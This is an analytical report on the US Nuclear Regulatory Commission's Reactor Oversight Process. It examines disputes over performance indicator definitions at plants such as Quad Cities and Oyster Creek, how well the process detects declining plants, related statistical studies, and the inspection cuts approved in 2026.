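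A 2007 case at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois shows how much can depend on when the clock starts. According to an NRC log of disputed cases, a steam valve for an emergency cooling pump failed during a test at 5 a.m. on September 4. By 11 p.m., the plant's staff had decided to shut down the reactor to repair the valve. They reduced power at 9:30 p.m. on September 7.

Exelon, the licensee, counted 88.5 hours from the valve's failure to the power reduction and called the reduction planned. The resident inspector counted 70.5 hours from the decision to shut down, which made it unplanned because it was less than 72 hours. The inspector argued that Exelon had not discovered the relevant condition until it knew that the repair required a power reduction. Exelon replied that the 72 hours already allowed time to diagnose a fault.

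The timing gives little sign that Exelon scheduled the power reduction to protect its indicator. It reduced power more than 16 hours after its own deadline had passed and 90 minutes before the inspector's. The rule could lead a licensee to postpone a repair for the sake of the indicator, but neither this dispute nor a later one at Oyster Creek is a documented case of that.

### Extra drills and coached teams

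A licensee can openly raise its emergency drill score by holding more drills. If its teams succeeded in 107 of 120 opportunities over two years, its score is 89.2 percent, which is White. If they then succeed in 20 more opportunities, and no old results drop out, the score rises to 127 out of 140, or 90.7 percent, which is Green.

Even ten successes in a row would be enough, because 117 out of 130 is exactly 90 percent. The NRC estimates that a full-scale drill provides about eight opportunities and a simulator session for one crew provides two, so the licensee might need only one drill and one session.

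Some NRC staff worried that extra drills would make the indicator less meaningful, and the group designing it discussed limiting the number of opportunities. The NRC decided against a limit because it wanted the teams to practice. No regulation requires a licensee to hold extra drills when its teams do badly, but the indicator gives it a reason to.

This argument is sound if the teams really improve, but a licensee can also benefit from luck. If each opportunity is independent, teams with a true success rate of 89.2 percent have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding 20 times in a row and a 32 percent chance of doing so 10 times in a row. The licensee chooses when to hold extra drills and can stop once the score is Green.

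The licensee also grades most of its own drills, and the right grade is not always obvious. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Task Force FAQ Log* (2014) includes a question from the Diablo Canyon plant in California about a simulated earthquake. Seven minutes into the exercise, the shift manager declared too low an emergency level, then corrected it three minutes later, still within the 15 minutes allowed. When the licensee asked industry experts how to score this, three counted two successes out of two and three others counted two out of three.

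The NRC paired the drill score with the participation indicator so that a licensee could not rely on one small team, coached through many "dress rehearsals" before the only scored drill. Taking part in a drill counts toward participation only if the drill's results also count toward the drill score. To stay Green, a site with 50 people in key emergency positions has to put at least 40 of them through scored drills or real events within two years. If it brings in poorly prepared people to raise participation, their mistakes lower the drill score.

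The industry objected that the second indicator measured activity, tracked participation that no regulation required, and penalized sites with more emergency staff than they needed. The NRC staff insisted on it, partly because they expected wide participation to expose weaknesses that the drill score does not cover, such as poor damage control or poor protection of workers.

The pairing does not rule out coaching, and up to ten of the 50 people could still miss every drill. But a licensee that rehearses 40 people until they perform well has done much of what the NRC wanted.

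### Disputes over definitions

Licensees and inspectors often disagree about whether an event counts, and the NRC settles these disputes through "frequently asked questions". Despite the name, many of them concern a single event at one plant. The NRC's *Performance Indicator Program* sets out the procedure:

1. The inspector asks the NRC's headquarters for an initial interpretation and discusses it with the licensee.
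2. If they still disagree, the licensee can submit a question. If it doesn't, the inspector treats the difference as a reporting error and considers enforcement.
3. A working group of NRC staff and industry representatives discusses the question at public meetings and drafts an answer.
4. The answer normally remains tentative until the next meeting, so that others can comment.
5. If the group cannot agree, typically by the second meeting after the question was introduced, an NRC division director decides.

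Approved answers become part of the reporting guidance, so a dispute at one plant can change what other licensees report.

The dispute at Oyster Creek in New Jersey began on the evening of September 28, 2012, when a saltwater leak in the plant's cooling pipes grew worse. The crew changed the reactor's power several times over the next day.

| Time | Power | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6:55 to 7:27 p.m. | 100% to 85% | Isolate the leaking section |
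| 11:05 p.m. to 12:15 a.m. | 85% to 73% | Adjust the control rods, as planned more than 72 hours earlier |
| 12:33 to 1:16 a.m. | 73% to 80% | Return toward full power, until managers decided to look at the leak again |
| 3:02 to 3:35 a.m. | 80% to 70% | Make further repairs |
| 3:39 to 6:43 p.m. | 70% to 100% | Return to full power after the repairs |

Exelon, which also ran this plant, argued that none of the power reductions counted. It treated them as separate steps of 15, 12 and 10 percentage points, each below the limit of 20, and the middle one had been planned. It also said the crew could have made the last repair at a higher power level.

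The resident inspectors looked at the whole episode. The guideline excludes equipment problems that a licensee repairs during a planned power reduction of more than 20 percent, but Exelon had reduced power by 30 percentage points to fix the leak and had not finished the repair during the planned reduction.

The NRC sided with the inspectors because the first power reduction had begun within 72 hours of the leak's discovery, power had fallen by 30 percentage points before the leak was fully repaired, and the work had continued for hours after the planned reduction. The staff also admitted that the exclusion was hard to apply because its purpose was unclear, and recommended rewriting it.

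The NRC's answer closed a loophole. If each step counted separately, a licensee could handle any problem with a series of 19-point reductions without reporting any of them. Counting the planned step is more debatable, but the two reductions made because of the leak total 25 points on their own.

The working group did not take up the question until almost a year after the leak, and the answer took effect on April 2, 2014, according to an NRC list of approved questions. The indicator covers only four quarters, so by then the event had dropped out of the plant's current score. The answer could still correct the record and guide other licensees.

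The NRC sided with the licensee in other disputes. In June 2013 a raccoon caused an electrical fault in the switchyard at Quad Cities, and the crew reduced power to about 60 percent. The guideline can exclude environmental events from the count if the licensee could not reasonably have prevented them. The resident inspectors thought this one should count because the plant had begun turning off the switchyard lights at night only a few days earlier. The NRC staff consulted an engineering standard on keeping animals out of substations and decided that an intact fence in a busy area was reasonable protection, with or without lights.

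The Mitigating System Performance Index depends partly on whether downtime is classified as planned. According to the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2025), if a licensee's planned downtime is below the plant's baseline, the calculation uses the baseline instead. This removes one incentive to skip maintenance, because doing less than the baseline does not improve the index. But it also means a licensee can benefit from classifying a repair as planned. Suppose the baseline is 100 hours and the licensee has had 60 hours of planned downtime. Another 20 hours would leave the index unchanged if classified as planned, but make it worse if classified as unplanned.

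In 2012 Exelon shut off an emergency injection system at each of two Dresden reactors to repair small steam leaks, and called the downtime planned. An inspector objected that plant rules had left Exelon no choice. The NRC accepted the label because the system would have worked even if the leaking pipe had broken completely.

Relabeling can also move an event to a more lenient indicator. A plant turns White above three unplanned scrams but only above six unplanned power changes. In June 2007 a pump motor failed at the Perry plant in Ohio, and power dropped from 86 to 55 percent. FirstEnergy counted the drop as an unplanned power change. Two days later it shut the reactor down with a manual scram, which it at first counted under neither indicator. It later agreed to count the shutdown as a second power change but maintained that the scram was planned, since the crew had rehearsed it on a simulator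 and followed the normal shutdown procedure. The resident inspector considered the scram unplanned.

In the Oyster Creek, raccoon, Dresden and Perry cases, the licensee and the inspectors agreed on the facts, and the licensee argued openly for a favorable reading rather than hiding the event. The cases do not show how often licensees choose such readings, because a licensee that agrees to count an event has no reason to submit a question. An unclear case that no inspector notices may also never reach the working group.

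### From lost heat removal to complicated scrams

Unclear definitions can also leave events uncounted without any dispute. Licensees were unsure which scrams counted under the old indicator for loss of normal heat removal. For example, many plants automatically stop their main feedwater pumps when the water level gets too high, and an early question in *Draft FAQs* was when this should count as a loss of heat removal.

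The pilot that began in 2000 showed the effect, though the numbers were small. Based on past rates, the NRC expected about 2.4 such scrams at the pilot plants in six months. Licensees reported two under a revised definition and none under the existing one, although the NRC concluded that both should have counted under the existing one too. The NRC added the revised definition to the guideline in January 2002.

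The questions continued, and in July 2007 an indicator for complicated scrams replaced the earlier one. According to the NRC, licensees now apply six tests to each scram and count it as complicated if it fails any of them. The new indicator covers one year instead of three, so it reflects more recent performance but drops events sooner.

Disputes over the complicated-scram indicator continued. Ten of the 51 questions on the NRC's list of those approved from 2013 to 2023 concerned it. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, the NEI proposal to retire the indicator, Riti (2026) reports that it was the subject of four of the eight questions submitted since 2022. Riti argues that the criteria do not suit every plant design, particularly newer reactors with passive safety systems, and that settling the questions takes time without making plants safer. The ordinary scram indicator already counts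 every complicated scram, and inspectors follow up each unplanned scram anyway.

The overlap is only partial. Two complicated scrams in a year turn this indicator White but normally leave the ordinary scram indicator Green. Inspectors may find and grade a deficiency behind the scrams, but if they don't, retiring the indicator would remove the only automatic reason for a supplemental inspection. King reports that every Greater-than-Green indicator from 2015 to 2024 involved disruptions to plant operation. NEI's proposal therefore affects the only group of indicators that left Green in those ten years.

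NRC staff planned to review indicators case by case starting in January 2026. In July, the NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026) for its inspection manual still listed the December 2024 edition of the indicators' technical basis, which covers complicated scrams.

### False data and the end of separate verification

Reporting is voluntary, but NRC regulations require any information a licensee provides to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Because inaccurate data can interfere with its oversight, the NRC can penalize licensees for it under its severity-level system, which allows fines. The NRC expects licensees to make a "reasonable, good faith" effort to follow the guideline, and inspectors have to judge whether they have done so.

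If errors make the staff lose confidence in a licensee's reporting, the NRC labels the indicator "discrepant" on its website. Inspectors then collect the missing information themselves, in addition to the baseline inspection. They return to normal checks only after the licensee has corrected the causes of the errors and shown that it can report accurately.

Until 2026, inspectors checked the data under a separate procedure, 71151. They compared the scram count with the event reports that licensees must also file, read operating logs, and sampled drill attendance records. For radiation safety, they looked at workers who had received more than a set dose on one visit to a controlled area, and checked at least ten of these doses against the limits for the job.

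Some indicators are much easier to falsify than others. A licensee can hardly hide a scram, which takes the plant off the grid and requires its own report. But the Mitigating System Performance Index depends partly on how many times equipment had to start, and licensees may estimate this number. In a simplified example, two failures in 100 starts give a failure rate of 2 percent, but if the licensee overestimates the starts at 150, the calculated rate falls to 1.3 percent. The NRC told inspectors to compare such estimates with test results and operating records, and to look for the reasons when a component's weight in the plant's risk model changed by more than 25 percent.

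King reports that inspectors using the procedure had documented "very few violations or findings" since 2000. Most concerned how licensees validated and reported the data, and very few changed an indicator's color and thereby moved the plant to another column of the Action Matrix. King's account mentions no deliberate falsification. FirstEnergy's false statements about the vessel head at Davis-Besse show that a licensee may mislead the NRC when a shutdown is at stake, but those statements did not concern the indicators.

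In February 2026 the staff proposed ending the separate procedure. They cited the small number of violations and inspectors' feeling that the checks took more time than their safety importance justified. The staff called verification fundamental to the oversight process and planned to move its important parts into the inspection of corrective action programs and the resident inspectors' routine monitoring. Inspectors would have more freedom to choose what to check at each plant. The Commission approved the change in March.

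The low number of violations is reasonable evidence that licensees usually report accurately, especially for events that leave other records. It is weaker evidence that the NRC can check less, since licensees may have reported carefully partly because they expected inspectors to check. Inspectors also checked only samples of some data, so they could have missed errors.

Emergency preparedness deserves the most attention because licensees score most of the drills themselves. Under the new program, inspectors verify these indicators every two years. The drill indicators also cover two years, so an inspector may check some results just before they drop out of the score. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, supported ending the separate procedure but wrote that the year's inspection changes together meant "greater reliance on licensees to identify and correct deficiencies".

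## Whether the process detects declining plants

An oversight process detects a decline if it flags the plant while there is still time to prevent serious trouble. It also has to leave most sound plants unflagged, because flagging every plant would catch every decline without showing which plants were declining. Measuring either ability requires knowing which plants were really declining, and nobody has a reliable list. The NRC's color ratings can't serve as one because their accuracy is in question, so the evidence is indirect.

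### The plants that reached Column 4

Few plants have gone beyond Column 3, and the NRC has never put one in Column 5. The table below lists the main cases. Its last column shows each reactor's average quarterly column placement from late 2000 to the end of 2023, taken from *Reactor Performance* (2024) by Beyond Nuclear, an advocacy group opposed to nuclear power. The average for all reactors was 1.22.

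| Plant | What first exposed the trouble | Time at the highest level | Average column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2, New York | Event: a steam generator tube failed (Red) | About 2 years | 1.41 |
| Cooper, Nebraska | Inspection: weak emergency preparedness (White) | About 3 years | 1.57 |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | Chance discovery during a repair (Red) | 2 years, shut down | 1.76 |
| Point Beach 1 and 2, Wisconsin | Licensee's review: faults in emergency feedwater pumps (Red) | About 3 years | 1.76 and 1.68 |
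| Perry, Ohio | Equipment failure: safety pumps (White) | Over 2 years | 1.72 |
| Palo Verde 3, Arizona | Licensee's review: air in emergency cooling pipes (Yellow) | About 2 years | 1.51 |
| Browns Ferry 1, Alabama | Equipment failure: a stuck valve (Red) | About 3 years | 1.60 |
| Fort Calhoun, Nebraska | Inspection: poor flood defenses (Yellow), then a fire (Red) | Over 3 years, mostly shut down | 2.28 |
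| Arkansas Nuclear One 1 and 2 | Event: the dropped generator part (Yellow) | About 3 years | 1.56 and 1.49 |
| Pilgrim, Massachusetts | Indicators: too many scrams (White) | Over 3 years | 1.69 |

Pilgrim was the only plant where an indicator gave the first sign of trouble. At most of the others, the first sign was a breakdown or the discovery of equipment that would not have worked in an accident. Some of these signs came too late to serve as warnings. At Indian Point 2, for example, the tube failure was itself the serious problem. Detection worked better at Fort Calhoun, where the NRC rated the flood defenses Yellow in 2010 and the Missouri River surrounded the plant the following summer.

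The Union of Concerned Scientists considers Palo Verde the process's greatest success. When the plant's results first turned bad, the owner blamed isolated incidents and statistical flukes. Extra inspections then found more such incidents, and the plant kept moving into columns with closer oversight until the owner replaced its senior managers. The new managers worked to improve the plant's performance instead of defending it. The warning came early, but the owner did not act on it until the NRC had escalated its oversight several times.

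The same group's list of the best performers is less encouraging. In January 2011 the group named ten reactors that had stayed in Column 1 for all of the first 40 quarters. Two of them, Arkansas Nuclear One Unit 2 and Pilgrim, were in Column 4 by the end of 2015. Entergy later dated the decline at Arkansas to 2007, so Unit 2 was probably already declining during the last three years of that period. Entergy also owned Pilgrim, and the company's staff cuts in 2007 and 2013 applied across its plants.

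San Onofre 3 in California was also on the list. It shut down in January 2012 after a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator, and it never restarted. Its average column was 1.06, among the best in the country. The tubes were wearing out because of a design fault, which the indicators do not cover.

### How often plants leave Column 1

In 2006 GAO reviewed the first five full years of results. Of 103 reactors, 79 had left Column 1 at least once, most of them for one or two White results, but only five had reached Column 4. The other 74 may have been flagged falsely, or the supplemental inspections may have stopped real declines. The figures can't show which, because every plant that left Column 1 received a supplemental inspection, leaving no comparison group without one.

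Inspectors had made more than 4,000 findings, of which 98 were Greater-than-Green: 86 White, 7 Yellow and 5 Red. If those 98 had been spread at random across the country's 65 sites, about 14 sites would have had none. In fact 23 had none, which suggests that the findings were concentrated at some sites. But 11 sites had more than two White findings, close to the 10 or so expected by chance, so luck could explain much of the difference between a site with one White finding and a site with three.

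A single White finding still mattered to licensees. Industry officials told GAO that it could put a plant in the "bottom quartile", so companies spent heavily to contest the color. At the plants GAO examined, settling the significance of such findings took from 24 to more than 200 days.

Of the more than 30,000 indicator results that licensees had submitted, all but 156 were Green, and those 156 were White. GAO compared this non-Green rate of about 0.5 percent with the 5 percent of plants that the NRC had expected to exceed each threshold. The comparison is misleading because the staff had based those thresholds on each plant's highest value over several years, so the 5 percent was a share of plants rather than of quarterly results.

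Counted by plant, however, the indicators were working roughly as designed in the five years GAO studied. If each of the 15 indicators had independently been White at 5 percent of plants, about 54 percent of plants would have had at least one White indicator. The actual figure was 57 of 103 plants, or 55 percent. The close match is partly luck, since the staff set some thresholds in other ways.

The performance indicators could fail to reveal problems even in the areas they measured. At one plant, the indicator for the emergency warning system had always been Green, although inspectors noted that the system did not always function properly. Several plant managers told GAO that they watched the thresholds closely and often acted well before an indicator crossed one. Acting early served the indicator's purpose if managers fixed the underlying problem, but not if they only improved the number,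 and the NRC would see Green either way.

GAO concluded that the process was not as effective as it could be at identifying early signs of decline. Its main example was Salem and the neighboring Hope Creek plant, where the NRC noticed the decline, but not from the color ratings. In 2004 the NRC confirmed problems with the site's safety culture, found that it had no adequate way to monitor them under the process, and had to depart from the Action Matrix to increase its oversight.

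Every plant that reached Column 4 in those years had an open cross-cutting issue in human performance or problem-solving, so these issues seemed more promising as a warning. But GAO counted issues that the NRC opened before or during the extra oversight, and inspectors already investigating a troubled plant are likely to find such weaknesses.

The Union of Concerned Scientists counted the reactors in each column over the process's first decade. In an average quarter, 80 reactors were in Column 1, 17 in Column 2, four in Column 3 and two in Column 4. Twenty reactors spent at least 40 percent of their quarters outside Column 1. Oconee 1 in South Carolina had the highest share, at 67.5 percent. The group took this as a sign that neither SALP nor the new process was effective.

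A long stay outside Column 1 reflects how slowly problems get fixed more than whether the NRC finds them. Some of the twenty recovered well. Braidwood 1 in Illinois was outside Column 1 for 17 of the first 40 quarters. Its average column over the 93 quarters to the end of 2023 was 1.18, or about 17 columns above the minimum in total (0.18 × 93). Each quarter outside Column 1 adds at least one to that total, so the plant must have spent nearly all the later years in Column 1. The same is true of Surry 1 in Virginia.

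The group's counts for the first decade give an average column of 1.30. Since Beyond Nuclear found 1.22 for the whole period, the average after 2010 must have been roughly 1.16. These averages are crude because they treat a move from Column 1 to 2 as equal to a move from 3 to 4.

### Differences between regions

The number of low-level findings varied widely among the four NRC regions. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) found that the region with the fewest reactors and the fewest inspection hours had the most. The table compares the figures, from CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*, with the share of reactors outside Column 1, calculated from the Union of Concerned Scientists' rounded counts.

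| Region | Low-level violations per reactor, 2000–2012 | Reactors outside Column 1, average for the first decade |
|---|---|---|
| West | 153.6 | 24% |
| Midwest | 131.2 | 25% |
| Northeast | 96.8 | 23% |
| Southeast | 57.1 | 19% |

The West recorded 2.7 times as many low-level violations per reactor as the Southeast, but its share of reactors outside Column 1 was only about a quarter higher. The differences in minor findings therefore had little effect on which column reactors were placed in, probably because higher-ranking staff review the serious findings.

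The NRC suggested that reactor age and inspection time might explain the gap, but GAO found that the data did not support this. It thought that owning several plants, which is most common in the Southeast, might help some licensees avoid violations. Counting by reactor also exaggerates the gap somewhat. The five plants with the most low-level violations per reactor, including Cooper with 363, all had a single reactor. At a site with two or three, the count divides a fault in a shared program among more reactors.

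Differences between inspectors were at least part of the cause of the gap between regions in Green findings. After the audit, the NRC gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same cases to judge. In December 2014 it confirmed that the regions were applying some of the guidance differently. King reports that the gap peaked in 2013 and narrowed after the NRC trained its inspectors.

Regional differences in issuing Green findings weakened the cross-cutting issue, one of the few tools for early warning. Most findings that count toward a cross-cutting issue are Green, so a plant in the West was more likely to reach the required number than an equally well-run plant in the Southeast.

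A count of findings is an unreliable measure of a plant's faults because it also depends on how likely inspectors are to notice and record each one. A plant with 100 faults and a 40 percent chance of detection produces 40 findings on average, the same as a plant with 50 faults and an 80 percent chance. Long before the present process began, Feinstein (1989) tried to separate the number of faults from the chance of detection in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*. The study used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred, allowing for those that inspectors missed, those that persisted from one inspection to the next, and differences in detection rates.

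Each region averaged five or six reactors outside Column 1, and the Union of Concerned Scientists suspected that this might be the number its inspectors could handle. The group relayed accounts from unnamed NRC insiders. In one, managers lowered a proposed Yellow finding to Green because no inspectors were free to follow it up. In another, managers raised a Green finding to White because they wanted more inspectors at the plant.

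The similar numbers across regions are weak evidence for this. Of all reactors, 22 percent were outside Column 1. At that rate, each region would have five to seven, close to what the group found, even without a limit on inspectors. The insiders' accounts would be more troubling if true, but the group called its evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal". It asked NRC headquarters to check whether the timing of findings followed the supply of inspectors.

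### Statistical studies

The most direct study of early warning used a survey of plant workers. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied answers from 2,876 people at 63 sites, collected in the summer of 2010. The workers rated 110 statements on topics such as whether safety took priority over production at their plant, and the researchers analyzed 60 of them. They averaged the scores for each site and compared them with its results in 2010 and 2011. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety organization.

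A correlation of −1 would mean that sites with better safety culture scores always had proportionally lower values on the other measure, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The following results are for the overall score.

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Findings with a cross-cutting cause | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Substantive cross-cutting issues | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.26 |
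| Action Matrix column | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Workers' allegations to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |

Sites where workers rated the safety culture lower in 2010 tended to be in higher columns of the matrix in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggested that a low score might reflect problems that were starting to add up and would bring an NRC response only later. If so, workers noticed the problems before they showed up in the site's position in the matrix.

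The evidence for such a delay is weak. With a correlation of −0.30, the survey accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in columns. With 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to −0.51, so the difference between the two years may be chance. When the researchers used nine aspects of safety culture together to predict the 2011 column, the result was not statistically significant. After adjustment for their number, the nine aspects explained none of the variation.

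The survey also took place only once, so it can't show what caused what. A poor safety culture may lead to scrams, but a year of scrams and extra inspections may also lower workers' opinion of their plant. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), a study for the NRC, had a similar problem with workers' allegations and human performance, and ran its regressions in both directions.

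*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) studied reactor safety but did not test the oversight process itself. About half of US reactors had passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes at sold and unsold reactors and found that safety improved after the sales. The measures included initiating events, fires and serious enforcement actions. Hausman acknowledged that the estimates were noisy because such events are rare.

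Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for initiating events after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method. The effect became much smaller and less significant. Since researchers can disagree about a change that affected half the country's reactors, the NRC is unlikely to detect a change at a single reactor from a few quarters of event data.

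Some evidence links closer scrutiny to safer operation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating license reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many statistical controls. But this finding concerns licensing rather than the oversight process, and long reviews may have differed from short ones in ways the controls did not capture.

None of these studies tests whether a plant's column predicts later serious events, but such a test looks feasible. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 14 "near-misses", events serious enough for the NRC to send a special inspection team, at 104 reactors in 2012. Columns 3 and 4 held about six reactors on average in the first decade, or about 60 reactor-years. At the 2012 rate, those reactors would have had about eight near-misses. At twice that rate, they would have had about 16, a number that chance alone would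 produce less than 1 percent of the time.

Researchers comparing later events at plants in different columns of the Action Matrix would have to leave out the events that put each plant in its column. A finding of no difference would also be hard to interpret, because extra oversight is supposed to prevent later events.

### Why so few plants leave Column 1 now

The results have improved greatly since 2000. King compared the early and recent years to support the staff's 2026 proposals.

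| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident sequence precursors per year | Down about 60 percent over 25 years |
| Scrams per year | Since 2020, about half the level of the first five years |
| Greater-than-Green findings per year | About 70 percent lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
| Greater-than-Green indicators per year | 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

The number of operating reactors fell over the period, but King found essentially the same trends per reactor. In its letters on performance in 2025, the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in Column 1, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The 95 include Palisades, which had not yet restarted. The other five were in Column 2: Hope Creek, South Texas 2, Summer, and both Watts Bar reactors. This put 5 percent of reactors outside Column 1, compared with 22 percent in the first decade.

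Plants have probably become safer. The decline in scrams is the best evidence, because scrams are easy to count and hard to hide, although their number rose slightly toward the end of the period. King also reports that the criteria for precursors have stayed fairly consistent. Precursors depend on risk models, so a failure that once counted may no longer count if the plant has added backup equipment, but that plant is also better protected. Green findings revealed by equipment problems rather than by inspectors' searches fell by 25 to 50 percent over twenty years. Fewer inspection hours can't explain the trends up to 2024, because the baseline program had shrunk by only about 7 percent.

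The indicators have also become less sensitive as performance has improved, because their thresholds are fixed and most date from the late 1990s. If scrams occur at random, a reactor that averages one a year has a 1.9 percent chance of a White scram indicator in any given year. At half that rate, the chance is 0.18 percent, or about 91 percent lower.

The 86 percent fall in Greater-than-Green indicators is thus about what the fall in scrams would produce, since all of the recent Greater-than-Green indicators involved disruptions to plant operation. It is not evidence of a separate, larger improvement. The lower scram rate also gives a plant more room to decline unnoticed. If a reactor that averages half a scram a year began to scram four times as often, it would still have only a 14 percent chance of a White scram indicator in any given year.

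Rule changes have also lowered the numbers. The revised security thresholds account for part of the fall in Greater-than-Green findings. Column 3 became harder to reach in 2016, and White findings have expired sooner since 2023.

Earlier expiry matters for any count of plants on a given date, because

plants in Column 2 ≈ plants entering per year × average stay in years

If ten plants enter Column 2 each year, about ten will be there at any time if each stays for a year, but only about five if each stays for six months, even with no change in performance. Waterford received its White finding for the diesel generator in 2025 and was back in Column 1 in time for the annual letters. Under the old rule, the finding would have counted for at least four quarters.

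Rule changes can't explain the fall in scrams, so the industry's improvement is real. But the share of plants in Column 1 exaggerates the improvement, and it is harder than it used to be to tell from a plant's column whether the plant is getting worse.

### The industry's own ratings

INPO, which the utilities founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island, also rates every plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Every few years, it sends a team of experienced staff from other plants to evaluate each site. INPO does not publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives see them, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

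INPO's ratings can draw on evidence that the Action Matrix leaves out. INPO can grade the quality of management, which the NRC has long been reluctant to do, and it can distinguish a good plant from an excellent one, while the NRC puts both in Column 1. Supporters of confidentiality argue that people at a plant speak more openly to visiting colleagues when their answers won't be made public. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO spots declining plants sooner than the NRC or is lenient with the companies that fund it.

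The survey study also used performance data that INPO collects, which allows a partial comparison. The safety culture score for 2010 had a correlation of −0.45 with INPO's 2011 index of chemical impurities in plant systems, and −0.31 with its 2011 measure of production lost to unplanned events. The correlation with the NRC's column was −0.30. The chemistry index may have correlated more strongly because continuous measures can show small differences between plants that a column hides. But neither measure is an INPO rating, and clean water chemistry does not by itself mean a low risk of core damage.

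The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance* credits two decades of improvement to the utilities' safety culture, the NRC, INPO and the use of risk information. These all acted on the same plants at the same time, so the overall trend can't show how much each contributed.

According to GAO, the NRC reviews the conclusions of INPO's evaluations to check that its own process is identifying similar problems. Old INPO ratings would be enough to test this publicly, since they would show whether INPO had marked down Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim while both were still in Column 1.

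## Cuts to inspection since 2018 and the dispute over them

In 2018 the nuclear industry asked the NRC for less inspection. The NRC staff proposed some of the cuts but later withdrew the proposals. An act of Congress in 2024 and a presidential order in 2025 revived the effort. In March 2026 the Commission approved the largest cut to baseline inspection since the Reactor Oversight Process began.

### The first attempt

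In March 2018 NEI published proposals for changing how the NRC regulates. According to the NRC's summary, NEI wanted the agency to eliminate White findings, let licensees handle low-risk violations without direct inspection, and stop using its own risk models of plants. That September, NEI sent 27 recommendations on the oversight process to Ho Nieh, an NRC official who later became the agency's chairman.

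Power Magazine's *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections* describes NEI's main requests. NEI asked for 20 percent fewer baseline inspection hours, and at least 25 percent fewer at plants with no Greater-than-Green results in the past year. It also wanted the NRC to stop issuing press releases about White findings. The industry argued that plants had become safer while inspection hours had grown by about 30 percent since 1999. The NRC staff counted the hours their procedures called for, rather than the hours inspectors had worked, and found an increase of just over 10 percent. Most of that increase came from security requirements the NRC imposed after September 11, 2001.

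In June 2019 the staff proposed a narrower set of changes. They wanted to inspect each licensee's corrective action program every three years instead of every two, drop a procedure on planning work to keep radiation doses low, and let findings expire once the licensee passed a supplemental inspection. They also proposed calling the significance of a White finding "low" instead of "low-to-moderate". An earlier staff paper covered engineering inspections.

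Commissioner Jeff Baran opposed cutting inspections to save money and wanted a public discussion before any vote. In remarks printed by Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), a commissioner objected to inspecting plants less when they perform well, because the NRC had designed the baseline program as the minimum for every plant. The commissioner expected performance to rise and fall in cycles if the NRC relaxed its oversight of these plants.

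The commissioner also defended White findings, using Pilgrim as an example. That plant reached Column 4 on three White results and no Yellow or Red ones, and inspectors then looked more closely and found major problems. If White results had not counted, the plant would have stayed in Column 1. The commissioner argued that the NRC needed its own risk models in case a licensee's model was wrong.

The Commission never approved the 2019 package. In August 2021 it let the staff withdraw both papers because they did not reflect new information (Vietti-Cook, 2021). NRC's *Staff Plan on Recommendations from SECY-18-0113 and SECY-19-0067* shows that the staff had already dropped the procedure on radiation doses and were reconsidering most of the other ideas. Several were later proposed separately. By early 2023 the Commission had approved a new four-year cycle of engineering inspections and a narrower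 way of grading emergency planning findings, and that year it also agreed to let White findings expire sooner. The inspection of corrective action programs stayed on its two-year cycle.

### Pressure from Congress and the president

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to speed up the deployment of new reactors. Section 507 required the NRC to report on specific improvements to its oversight and inspection programs, including ways to match inspection effort to safety significance. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. Section 5(g) of the order went further than the act by directing the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks".

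The NRC staff sent their first response to the Commission on June 5, 2025, in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045). Under one change, which took effect on July 1 without a Commission vote, the staff told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples, or items to examine, in each inspection procedure's range. Inspectors had normally aimed for the average. For fire protection, the range was 16 to 24 samples, so the target fell from about 20 to 16.

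The Commission approved further changes in January 2026 (Safford, 2026). A White finding that the licensee identified itself no longer counts in the Action Matrix, although inspectors still follow it up. This gives licensees a reason to look for their own faults, but a plant's column may not reflect some significant problems. The NRC also revised the criteria for entering Columns 2, 3 and 4. For cross-cutting issues, inspectors now record only the broad area behind a finding, such as human performance, not the specific behavior.

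The staff had meant to revise the performance indicators before cutting inspection further. Better indicators would have covered more of each cornerstone, so the staff could have dropped inspections that duplicated them. This followed the original design, in which inspectors covered whatever the indicators missed. King reports that the staff gave up the plan shortly after starting because they no longer expected new indicators to bring the hoped-for benefits. Industry representatives had told the staff that the agency already had access to enough plant data to decide where to inspect.

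The staff therefore cut inspection while the indicators still had the same gaps, such as not covering design faults or the quality of corrective action programs. Crowell regretted this in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, partly because a full review could have produced an approach that also suited the new reactor designs expected over the next decade.

### What the staff proposed to cut

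King's paper, SECY-26-0014, went to the Commission on February 6, 2026. The table shows yearly hours of direct inspection at a site with two pressurized water reactors. The proposed figures include the changes made in 2025 and the security cuts, which the staff proposed in a separate paper.

| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
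| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
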